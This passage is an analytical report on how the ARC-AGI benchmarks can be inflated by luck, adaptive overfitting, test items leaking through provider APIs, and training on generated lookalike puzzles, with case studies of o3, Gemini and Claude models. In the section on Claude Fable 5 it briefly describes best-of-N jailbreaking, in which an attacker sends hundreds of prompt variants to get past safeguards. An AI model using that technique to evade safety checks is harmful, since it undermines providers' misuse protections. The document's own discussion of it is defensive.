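The same applies to comparing scores on the two hidden sets, which could in principle reveal leaked tasks. In Nguyen and Trinh's runs, NVARC's model scored about 5 points higher on the semi-private tasks than NVARC's competition entry did on the fully private ones. That is less than half the gap needed, and the two systems may have differed slightly.

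### The best of many entries

A leaderboard adds another source of error, because people pay most attention to the highest score. Suppose 100 teams each submit a system with a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent. On 120 tasks, the best score is expected to be about 11 percentage points, or 2.5 standard errors, above the true accuracy. The winner would score about 61% even though no system had memorised anything, and would score 50% on average on a new set of tasks. With 10 entries the expected excess is 7 points, and with 1,000 it is 15.

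Real entries often share methods and fail on the same tasks, which reduces how much luck inflates the best score. If the correlation between entries' scores is 0.75, the excess for the best of 100 is about 6 points, half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in that year's competition, about 12 per team. A team that submits 12 similar versions of one system and keeps the best will gain only a few points by luck, but the leader of the whole field is selected from far more entries, so luck can add more to its score.

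Besides picking their luckiest entry, contestants can use each score to design the next entry. Suppose a test has 120 yes/no questions, and a contestant submits 120 sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below half, the contestant reverses all its answers, so that each set becomes slightly better than chance. A majority vote over the 120 sets will get about 79% of the questions right, although the contestant has not read any of them. The same method would get 50% on new questions.

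This trick wouldn't work on ARC, where a random grid is almost never right and contestants submit programs without seeing the hidden tasks. But a contestant could, for example, make a working solver skip every puzzle that contains blue. The drop in its score would show what share of the hidden tasks it had been solving contain blue. Ordinary trial and error can also reveal information about the hidden tasks, even if nobody is trying to extract it.

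ARC-AGI-1's organisers used the same 100 private tasks for leaderboard feedback in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimated that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on those tasks. They considered the risk of gradual overfitting substantial, but did not measure how much had occurred.

The ARC-AGI-2 competition separates feedback from the final ranking. Each entry runs offline on all 240 hidden tasks, but the live leaderboard shows only its score on the 120 semi-private ones. Contestants don't learn their scores on the fully private tasks until the competition ends, so they can't spend months tuning their systems to those scores. The winning score still benefits from some luck, since it is the best of many.

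Kaggle, the company that hosts the competition, has long used this arrangement. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest with almost 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and reached first place on the public leaderboard, but it came eighth in the final ranking. Its public score had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private data.

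### A leaderboard that gives away less

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tried to make the live leaderboard more reliable. Their method shows a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and a team's entries really score 50%, 52%, 49% and 56%. The leaderboard shows 50%, 50%, 50% and 55%. The team can't tell that its second entry did slightly better than its third, so it can't exploit small differences that may be due to chance. The displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many entries the team submits.

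Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n the number of test items. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). Under a deliberate attack, an ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. In a real Kaggle contest, however, they found little overfitting, and the two methods produced very similar rankings.

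The guarantee is of little use for a benchmark as small as ARC. With 10,000 entries and 120 tasks, the bound is about 42 percentage points, ignoring constants. Bringing it below 5 points would take around 100,000 tasks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. A separate final set protects ARC better.

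Neither method is meant to detect training on generated tasks that resemble the test. Blum and Hardt define a system's true score as its expected performance on the distribution that the test items came from. A developer who trains a system on that distribution improves its true score, so a perfectly accurate leaderboard would include the whole gain.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and looked at whether private ones stay useful for longer. They called a benchmark saturated when its top models scored too similarly to tell apart. They found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark once developers know what its tasks are like.

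Training on tasks that resemble the test would produce this result, but so would real improvement in the models. The evidence is also thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues found stronger evidence that benchmarks with more test items were less saturated. This is partly because their measure divides the spread of the top scores by a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. Still, their advice to use larger tests fits the calculations above.

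Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. Chollet and colleagues found and corrected small errors in a handful of ARC-AGI-2 demonstrations, even though people had solved the tasks. If similar errors remain in the hidden sets, only the organisers and their trusted partners can find them. Outside researchers also can't confirm that the sets are equally difficult.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions and answers. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores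 predict college grades.

They are more critical of benchmarks that also keep their design private. A company that runs a secret test may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders cannot check whether the test favours its clients. Separate secret leaderboards can also rank the same models differently, with no way to find out why.

The case for private test content rests partly on economic models in which hiding or randomising part of a test discourages gaming. Truong and colleagues point out that the models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, including whether test takers respond by gaming the test or by really improving. Training on generated tasks that resemble the test is hard to classify in these models because it may involve some of both.

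But their compromise would do little to prevent it, because ARC Prize already publishes the format and the example puzzles that developers imitate. Hiding these would make similar puzzles harder to produce, but researchers would then have much less reason to trust the scores.

Organisers can at least limit how long the content stays secret. When Zhang and colleagues introduced GSM1k, they promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. They also held back some extra problems in case the main set leaked through the companies whose models they tested. Publishing a retired test lets outsiders check its problems and how closely it matches the original benchmark, but it also gives developers more examples to imitate.

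## How test items leak through APIs

Companies run their closed models on their own servers and let outside programs use them through an API. To test such a model on private tasks, an organiser has to send the company those tasks. Truong and colleagues point out that the company could then store the full text of every task or later train on it.

### From the tester's computer to the training data

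Suppose ARC Prize tests a closed model on a semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize's program turns the demonstrations and the test input into text and sends them to the model's provider. The correct output can stay on ARC Prize's computer. The table shows what happens to the puzzle next.

| Where the puzzle is | What could go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| With the model during the test | The model types the puzzle into a web search | ARC Prize leaves web search off |
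| On the way to the provider | An outsider intercepts it | Encryption |
| In the memory of the provider's servers | The provider copies it | A contract |
| In the provider's logs | The provider keeps it for later use | A zero data retention agreement |
| On a staff member's screen | An engineer or safety reviewer reads it | The provider's own access controls |
| In a training dataset | A later model trains on it | A contract that outsiders cannot check |

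ARC Prize can rely on technical barriers only in the first two rows. The provider has to decrypt the puzzle to run the model on it, and from then on ARC Prize depends on the provider's promises.

The most useful of these promises is zero data retention, because a provider that never stored a prompt can't later train on it by accident. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, by Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), describes the limits of such promises. Organisers have to trust the provider not to change its policy, and they have to trust everyone who handles the data to follow it without error, since one forgotten debugging log could be enough for a leak.

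Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, recommend treating test data as leaked as soon as anyone sends it over a network. This probably overstates how much leaks, since most tasks sent under these agreements may never reach a training set. It makes more sense as a precaution, because nobody outside the company can tell which tasks have been used for training.

The risk also grows with the number of companies. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for models from 14 companies between June and November 2026. If each company had an independent 1% chance of letting the tasks into its training data, the chance that at least one did so would be about 13%.

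Withholding the answers protects the tasks less as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so a log of its outputs would contain the right answer to nearly every task. ARC Prize often runs the same test at several reasoning levels, so someone with the log could compare answers across runs to find the reliable ones.

### What one leaked task is worth

If one question leaks from an ordinary test of 120 questions, a model can memorise the answer and gain at most 0.8 percentage points. A leaked few-shot task can raise a score more because it includes demonstrations. A developer can study them and write a program that generates new examples of the same rule, as Hodel and Moffitt did for the public ARC puzzles. A model can then train on thousands of these examples, even if the developer never sees the answer to the test input.

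Developers can also use leaked tasks as seeds to generate puzzles with new rules. BARC produced 400,000 puzzles from at most 160 seeds, so the 120 semi-private tasks would be almost enough to build a similar collection. Training on that collection would probably raise scores on the fully private tasks too, since ARC Prize calibrated the two sets to be similar. Comparing scores on the two sets would then underestimate the effect of the leak.

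Even a few tasks can show what the designers favour. If one hidden task in five involves counting, someone who sees ten hidden tasks has an 89% chance of seeing at least one counting task. That person can then add counting puzzles to the training data, even after the company has deleted the tasks.

How much a developer learns from leaked test items depends on what the public tasks already show. ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks closely resemble the hidden ones, so a developer learns little more about the task distribution from a leaked task. A leak from ARC-AGI-3 would probably reveal more, because its designers deliberately kept some of the hidden games' content out of the public games. The provider needs to see only the screens and the model's moves, not the game's code, but if the model finishes nearly every game, these form a fairly complete record of how the games work.

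### ARC Prize's rules for providers

ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, and it signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It tests only selected models, partly to limit how often the hidden tasks leave its control. It also tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they develop a model.

ARC Prize's other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. This can't undo a leak, but it limits how long the leak matters, because a leaked grid puzzle is of little use in ARC-AGI-3's games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, 2026 is the last year the official Kaggle competition uses ARC-AGI-2. But ARC Prize was still publishing ARC-AGI-2 scores for new commercial models that November, so it was still sending the semi-private tasks to companies.

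ARC Prize says it calls the set "semi-private" because limited leakage is possible over time. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, but with sets this small, only a large effect would be clear.

### The delayed test of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, these rules kept Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest available models, off ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. Anthropic had just released the model, a version of its Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began keeping all prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models for 30 days on June 9. The change affected organisations that had used Claude with zero data retention, including those using it through another company's cloud service.

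*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. ARC Prize said it would publish the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

Anthropic kept the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Larger patterns, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign, may appear only when automated systems can examine many requests together.

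By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data.

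ARC Prize still had good reasons to refuse. A copy of its policy from May 2026 shows that it required zero data retention before Anthropic made the change. If it had made an exception for one company, others could have asked for the same. It also had no way to confirm that Anthropic had deleted the tasks. A leak would have been permanent, whereas a late score does little harm.

The two organisations' aims were largely compatible. Anthropic wanted to catch customers who misuse its models, and a known evaluator that sends puzzles about coloured grids poses little risk of misuse. Exempting such evaluators would probably reduce safety very little.

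ARC Prize eventually scored Fable 5, and its results page lists 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 for that model, 90.0% for Fable 5.1 and 93.8% for Fable 5.2. The date beside Fable 5's score is June 9, which must be the release date because ARC Prize declined to test the model at launch. The page doesn't give the terms on which ARC Prize ran any of these tests.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic granted an exemption. Its *Covered Models* page, which lists models up to November 2026, offers eligible customers zero data retention with all three Fable models for a limited time. The offer is for internal business applications, so Anthropic may have counted a benchmark test as one or made a separate agreement.

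Anthropic plans to replace this temporary option with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. That could suit evaluators well, because their test tasks would stay in their own storage while automated safety checks continued.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Researchers have found many cases of companies receiving test data but can rarely show that a company trained on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 255 papers involving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and checked how each team had used the models. This mattered because OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but, from March 2023, not on data sent through the API unless the customer agreed.

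Balloccu and colleagues estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in roughly a year. This figure counts data that OpenAI was free to use, and doesn't show how much it used. Many of the benchmarks were already public, so the exposure may have made little difference to them. But the study shows how easily test data can reach a company through ordinary research. Two teams could send the same questions to the same model under very different terms, just because one used the website and the other the API.

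A second case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site has to send each prompt to the companies that run the two models, so a company whose models appear often receives a large sample of the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%.

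Singh and colleagues then measured how much this data could help. They trained versions of a small language model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts chosen from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not improve. The gain therefore seems largely specific to prompts like the Arena's.

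The Arena's operators replied that the experiment measured performance on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers, rather than on the Arena, where people vote. They also disputed the paper's figures on how often open models appear. The first objection is fair, so the doubled win rate does not predict how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. But the experiment still shows that training on prompts received during testing can greatly improve a model's results on similar ones.

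FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raised a different concern because OpenAI, whose models were tested on it, had also paid for it. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, which disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI then confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

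Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with its contributors. It also began to set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Withholding the solutions is a sensible protection for mathematics, where the question may give little help with the answer. It would protect a few-shot benchmark much less, because the questions include the demonstrations.

ARC Prize also takes money from companies it tests. In 2025 it announced that five AI labs had become donors and that their donations would not affect how it verified scores. Its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the hidden tasks, which avoids the main problem with FrontierMath.

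### Testing without trusting the provider

Organisers have several ways to rely less, or not at all, on a provider's promises. Each has a drawback, and some are difficult or impossible to use with closed models.

| Method | Main cost | Use with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Run submitted code offline | The host has to supply the computing power | Only if the company hands over its model |
| Run open weights on the tester's machines | The tester needs suitable hardware | None |
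| Use secure hardware | The provider has to adapt its systems | Possible if the provider agrees |
| Use each task once | Designers have to keep writing new tasks | Possible, even through an API |

Kaggle runs the entries to ARC Prize's competition on machines without internet access. Chollet and colleagues describe the fully private test set used there as "theoretically free from leakage". The organisers still have to trust Kaggle, whose owner, Google, has its own models on ARC Prize's leaderboard. There is no sign that Google has misused its position.

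Offline entries also have much less computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each, whereas a verified test of a commercial model can cost up to $10,000. The effect on scores now depends on the benchmark. The best offline entry of 2026 came within 5 percentage points of GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%, while several closed models tested through APIs scored above 97%.

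Companies sometimes hand over closed software for testing. Developers of face recognition systems have long submitted their programs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on images it keeps secret. A leading language model is much harder to hand over, because it needs many powerful processors and anyone who stole its weights would have the company's main product.

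If a developer publishes a model's weights, a tester can download them and disconnect the machine before loading the tasks, so the developer never sees the test. But this works only if the tester runs the model privately. When the creator of an open model offers no API, ARC Prize uses another public provider, which still sends the tasks to an outside company.

**Secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The provider supplies an encrypted model, the tester supplies encrypted tasks, and the chip produces a signed record of the program it is running. Both sides check that this program only runs the test and returns the score, then release their decryption keys to it. The test can then run without revealing the tasks to the provider or the weights to the tester.

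Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Private Benchmarking to Prevent Contamination and Improve Comparative Evaluation of LLMs* and found that the protection required almost no extra computing. They also tried cryptographic methods that don't depend on a trusted chip, but these required much more.

The practical obstacles are larger than you would expect from the running cost. A provider would have to adapt a system that may spread one model over many machines, and let an outsider check the software that handles the model's weights. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors. Automated safety filters could run inside the protected area, but staff could not review suspicious prompts afterwards, so a company with Anthropic's concerns might still object.

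If an organiser uses each task only once, it doesn't matter whether the task leaks after the test. Sculley and colleagues give several examples from Kaggle. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize organisers froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, so no answers existed to leak.

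New tasks can still reveal their answers if the organisers make mistakes when creating them. In a Kaggle contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers' program stored the inserted signals at a lower numerical precision than the background. The difference was tiny but enough to tell which samples contained a signal.

Single-use tasks work best when all models are tested at the same time, but companies release models throughout the year. ARC Prize's results page lists 43 models between June and November 2026. Giving each one its own set of 120 unused tasks would have required 5,160 tasks. With about nine human testers per task, as for ARC-AGI-2, calibrating them would have taken around 46,000 attempts. ARC Prize could instead test all the new models together every three months, but some scores would arrive long after the model's release.

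None of these methods stops a developer from training on lookalike tasks, because generating them takes only the public examples.

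## Signs that frontier models practised on lookalike tasks

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they have to rely on what companies disclose and how the models behave. This evidence shows that some leading models trained on ARC data, but it is much less informative about whether they trained on generated lookalike tasks.

### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 tasks.

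Some commentators called this cheating. Their stronger objection was that ARC Prize's chart placed o3, labelled "tuned", beside general-purpose models that had not, as far as anyone knew, trained for ARC in the same way. Training on 300 of these puzzles teaches a model what kinds of rule are likely to appear. They also asked why OpenAI had not published a score for o3 trained without the ARC data, if that version was just as good.

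Defenders replied that a training set is there to train on. Chollet and colleagues likewise describe the ARC-AGI-2 training set as a repository of tasks "intended for model training". The winning competition entry of 2024 had also trained on ARC puzzles and many altered copies of them. An OpenAI employee wrote that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further ARC-specific training on the final version. Chollet wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC data.

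OpenAI does not seem to have cheated, but the objection to the comparison seems right. OpenAI had disclosed that it trained o3 on the benchmark's own training examples, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats this as a milder problem than training on test items. In the guide's example, a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may still need to reason to solve the fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to apply a familiar pattern to the next one. o3 had trained on 300 puzzles, which puts it somewhere between these two cases and far from a model that has practised on a million.

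We can infer little about the effect of the ARC tasks from their tiny share of the data. Nguyen and Trinh gained almost 3 points from 1,147 real tasks. The effect also depends on how OpenAI used the tasks to train o3, which it did not explain. A model would probably learn very little from reading 300 solved puzzles once among billions of pages of text, but in reinforcement learning it could have attempted each puzzle hundreds of times. The employee's statement is compatible with either kind of training.

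### Why the released o3 doesn't settle it

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores on the same 100 tasks, 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score is slightly too low because ARC Prize counted seven unanswered tasks as wrong, but it would have been 60% even if the model had solved all seven.

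The missing ARC data may not fully explain the fall from 75.7% to 53%, because the released o3 was a different model. It could also take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products and gave it less computing power during the test. Computing power alone could explain a good part of the gap, since the early version gained 12 points when it drew more samples. ARC Prize also thought the released version had probably been exposed to some of the ARC tasks indirectly, because they are public.

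The released model's score of about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of whether it practised on lookalike tasks. ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people about ten times as long, so the model may have scored low just because they were too hard. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise.

A fair comparison would test two versions of the early o3 on the same computing budget, one trained with the ARC tasks and one trained without them. ARC Prize acknowledged in December 2024 that it had not tested a version trained without them, and its April results did not include one.

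### Colours that the prompt never mentioned

ARC Prize found a different sign of practice when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. People usually see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, but language models receive them as grids of digits. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning, as Chollet and colleagues quote it, included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

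Those are ARC's own colours for 3 and 6. The model is unlikely to have guessed them or borrowed them from another well-known scheme. In standard terminal colour codes, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan, and on resistors they are orange and blue. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

Gemini could have learned these colours without practising on generated puzzles. They appear in articles about the benchmark and in the code that displays the public tasks, and practice on the public tasks alone would also be enough. Recognising an ARC puzzle may well help a model solve it, because the rule is then likely to involve objects, symmetry or counting. But the colour names don't show how far Gemini's practice had narrowed the possible rules.

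Chollet and colleagues claim that models are now overfitting to the first two benchmarks, "accidentally or intentionally", but admit they "cannot precisely quantify the magnitude" of the effect.

They also argue that AI systems reason well where the model already has broad knowledge of the subject and a program can check the answers, citing mathematics, competitive programming and ARC. Practice on lookalike tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement in reasoning from training on other checkable problems.

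However, some evidence suggests that practice has not taught models to recognise most of ARC's rules on sight. If it had, they should be able to answer with little reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning during the test. Similarly, Qwen3.8-27B scores about 42% on ARC-AGI-2 with reasoning and 1.5% without. These models still need to work through each puzzle, whatever practice they have had, but practice may have made that work easier, particularly if they trained on written-out solutions to similar puzzles.

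### Changing the symbols but not the rule

If a model has come to depend on ARC's usual format, its score should fall when the format changes but the rules stay the same. Beger, Yi and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They replaced every digit in the public evaluation tasks with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, and so on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two runs.

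| Benchmark | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2 | 63.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5 | 13.5 |

The average fell by 14 points on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and by 8 points on the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The first drop is too large to be chance, but the second is less certain because it comes from fewer tasks.

Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, think GPT-5.2 overfitted to the digits by training on ARC tasks. That could be right, but the symbols may also be harder for reasons unrelated to ARC training. Language models have been trained on far more tables of numbers than of punctuation marks. A zero, unlike an exclamation mark, also suggests an empty cell, which is what it usually means in ARC.

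Shuffling the digits would be a better test. If 3 became 7 and 7 became 1, the model would still see a grid of numbers, but the numbers would no longer match ARC's colours. A drop in the score would then be good evidence that the model had learned habits specific to ARC. If the score didn't drop, that would prove little, because developers often recolour their training puzzles, and a model that had practised on many recoloured lookalikes would probably score about the same.

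The main experiment in the same study used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the rule and the answer. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test.

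About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the demonstrations. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules. A high score can therefore overstate how often a model has found the intended rule.

These shortcuts are not a clear sign of practice, though. A model trained on many recoloured puzzles should have learned that 7 is not "more" than 3 when both numbers only stand for colours. Gemini's rule looks more like that of a model that had not fully learned ARC's conventions.

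Other changes of format can lower a score for reasons unrelated to practice. With programming tools, o3 scored 75.6% on ConceptARC when it received the grids as text, but 29.2% when it received images. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles, so in some cases it had found the rule but failed to produce the right grid. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that ARC-style puzzles test perception as well as reasoning, and that researchers should separate the two. Changing the symbols raises the same problem, since the new grid may be harder to read.

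### New questions and new puzzles

Another approach is to keep the puzzle and change the question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides giving the usual answer, each model had to do five other things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
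- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The three proprietary models answered the usual question correctly on 84 to 89% of the tasks. Across all five models, the share of tasks on which a model passed all five other tests was only 21 to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes at once, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five just 44% of the time.

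A model that had practised mainly on producing output grids might show this pattern, and one comparison is suggestive. Claude Opus 4.6, which had reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1 data, scored 87.6% on the usual question and 37.6% on the combined tests. Kimi K2.5 scored only 63.4% on the usual question but 38.6% on the combined tests. However, MiniMax M2.5 fell about as far as Claude, from 72.9% to 20.6%, and there is no similar report about its training. The researchers think the other models have probably had similar exposure to ARC, so the study probably has no unexposed model for comparison.

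Beger and colleagues also made 50 new puzzles by hand. On these, the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8% of the time, and their scores on the usual question fell too. The drop could be because the puzzles were less familiar or because they were harder. The team put the new set somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, whereas the public training tasks are among the easiest in the series. Their only human check was to show each puzzle to two or three team members and keep it if at least one solved it. Claude led on five of the six measures, so its advantage was not confined to old puzzles, but it also used far more tokens than the other models.

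ConceptARC's original tasks have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They produced the tasks with a generator that combines a scene, a way of choosing objects and an action to perform on them, and they checked every task by hand.

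The evaluation focused on open-weight models, so its results may not apply to the strongest closed models. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. Each task has ten test inputs, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Qwen's scores ranged from 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid to 33% on counting.

The tasks were new, so Qwen must have done more than remember answers. It could still have practised on similar tasks, because the concepts are public and it is easy to write a program that generates tasks from them. But any such practice left large gaps. Qwen scored 33% on counting, one of the basic skills ARC assumes, and a model that had practised on many puzzles across this range would probably have done better.

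### What developers have disclosed

Companies' own statements are more direct evidence than any of these tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's tests and safety, Anthropic states that it trained the model on the public dataset for ARC-AGI-1 but did not train it "specifically for ARC-AGI-2". ARC Prize measured the model's scores as 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

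The second score still reflects some ARC practice, because the two benchmarks share a format and some public training tasks. The word "specifically" also means the statement doesn't rule out training on a general collection of puzzles that happens to include similar ones. Neither it nor OpenAI's comments on o3 mention generated ARC puzzles, so they don't show whether developers used them.

NVIDIA has been more open, since it gives away the Nemotron dataset of ARC-style training puzzles described earlier. Any other company could use that dataset, or the free generators for the 400 public tasks, without telling anyone.

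Developers also have a motive to train on tasks like ARC's. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results when they released models in 2025. But even a company that is not trying to beat ARC may collect every kind of puzzle that a program can check in order to improve its model's reasoning, and ARC-style grids are an obvious choice.

### How strong the evidence is

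| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic each trained at least one model on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Established | Statements from both companies |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think had met ARC data in training | Established | It used ARC's colour code without a prompt |
| Most other leading models have met ARC data | Likely | The tasks have been public since 2019 |
| At least one leading closed model practised on generated ARC-like tasks | Likely | The tasks are cheap, available and easy to check |
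| A particular closed model did so | Unknown | The tests can't tell generated tasks from public ones |
| A developer did so in order to raise its ARC score | Unknown | Developers also want puzzles for general training |
| The number of points such practice added | Unknown | No controlled comparison of a closed model |

The fourth claim is the most open to dispute because it rests on developers' opportunity and motive rather than on anything seen in a model. It would be surprising if every leading developer had ignored a free source of checkable reasoning problems, but nobody has caught one using it.

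### An experiment that would settle the matter

A developer could measure the effect of ARC practice by training three copies of one base model, giving each the same amount of training and the same test. The first would train on public and generated ARC tasks, the second on programming problems instead, and the third on the public ARC tasks, with programming problems replacing the generated ones. Comparing the first two would show the total effect of ARC practice, and the third would separate the effect of the public tasks from that of the generated ones. The scores in this table are invented.

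| Extra training | Hidden ARC tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems only | 50% | 50% |
| Programming problems and public ARC tasks | 56% | 51% |
| Public ARC tasks and a million generated ones | 76% | 56% |

The unfamiliar tasks would be equally hard but unlike the kinds the model practised on. In this example, training on the generated tasks adds 20 points on ARC and 5 on the unfamiliar tasks, so about 15 of the 20 points are specific to ARC-like puzzles and 5 reflect a more general gain.

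The test sets would need to be larger than ARC's. Suppose two copies disagree on 30% of the tasks in each set. With 120 tasks per set, the gain on ARC would have to exceed the gain elsewhere by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points would require about 470 tasks per set. The experimenter should also run each version of the training several times, because identical runs can produce models of slightly different ability.

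A harder problem is that the base model has probably already been trained on ARC material. The first copy would then start with some of the practice that the experiment is supposed to withhold, and the measured effect would be too small. The cleanest solution is to remove ARC material before training the base model, but this is very expensive for a large model. A company that knows what is in its training data could more cheaply go back to a checkpoint from before the ARC tasks were introduced and repeat only the later training without them.

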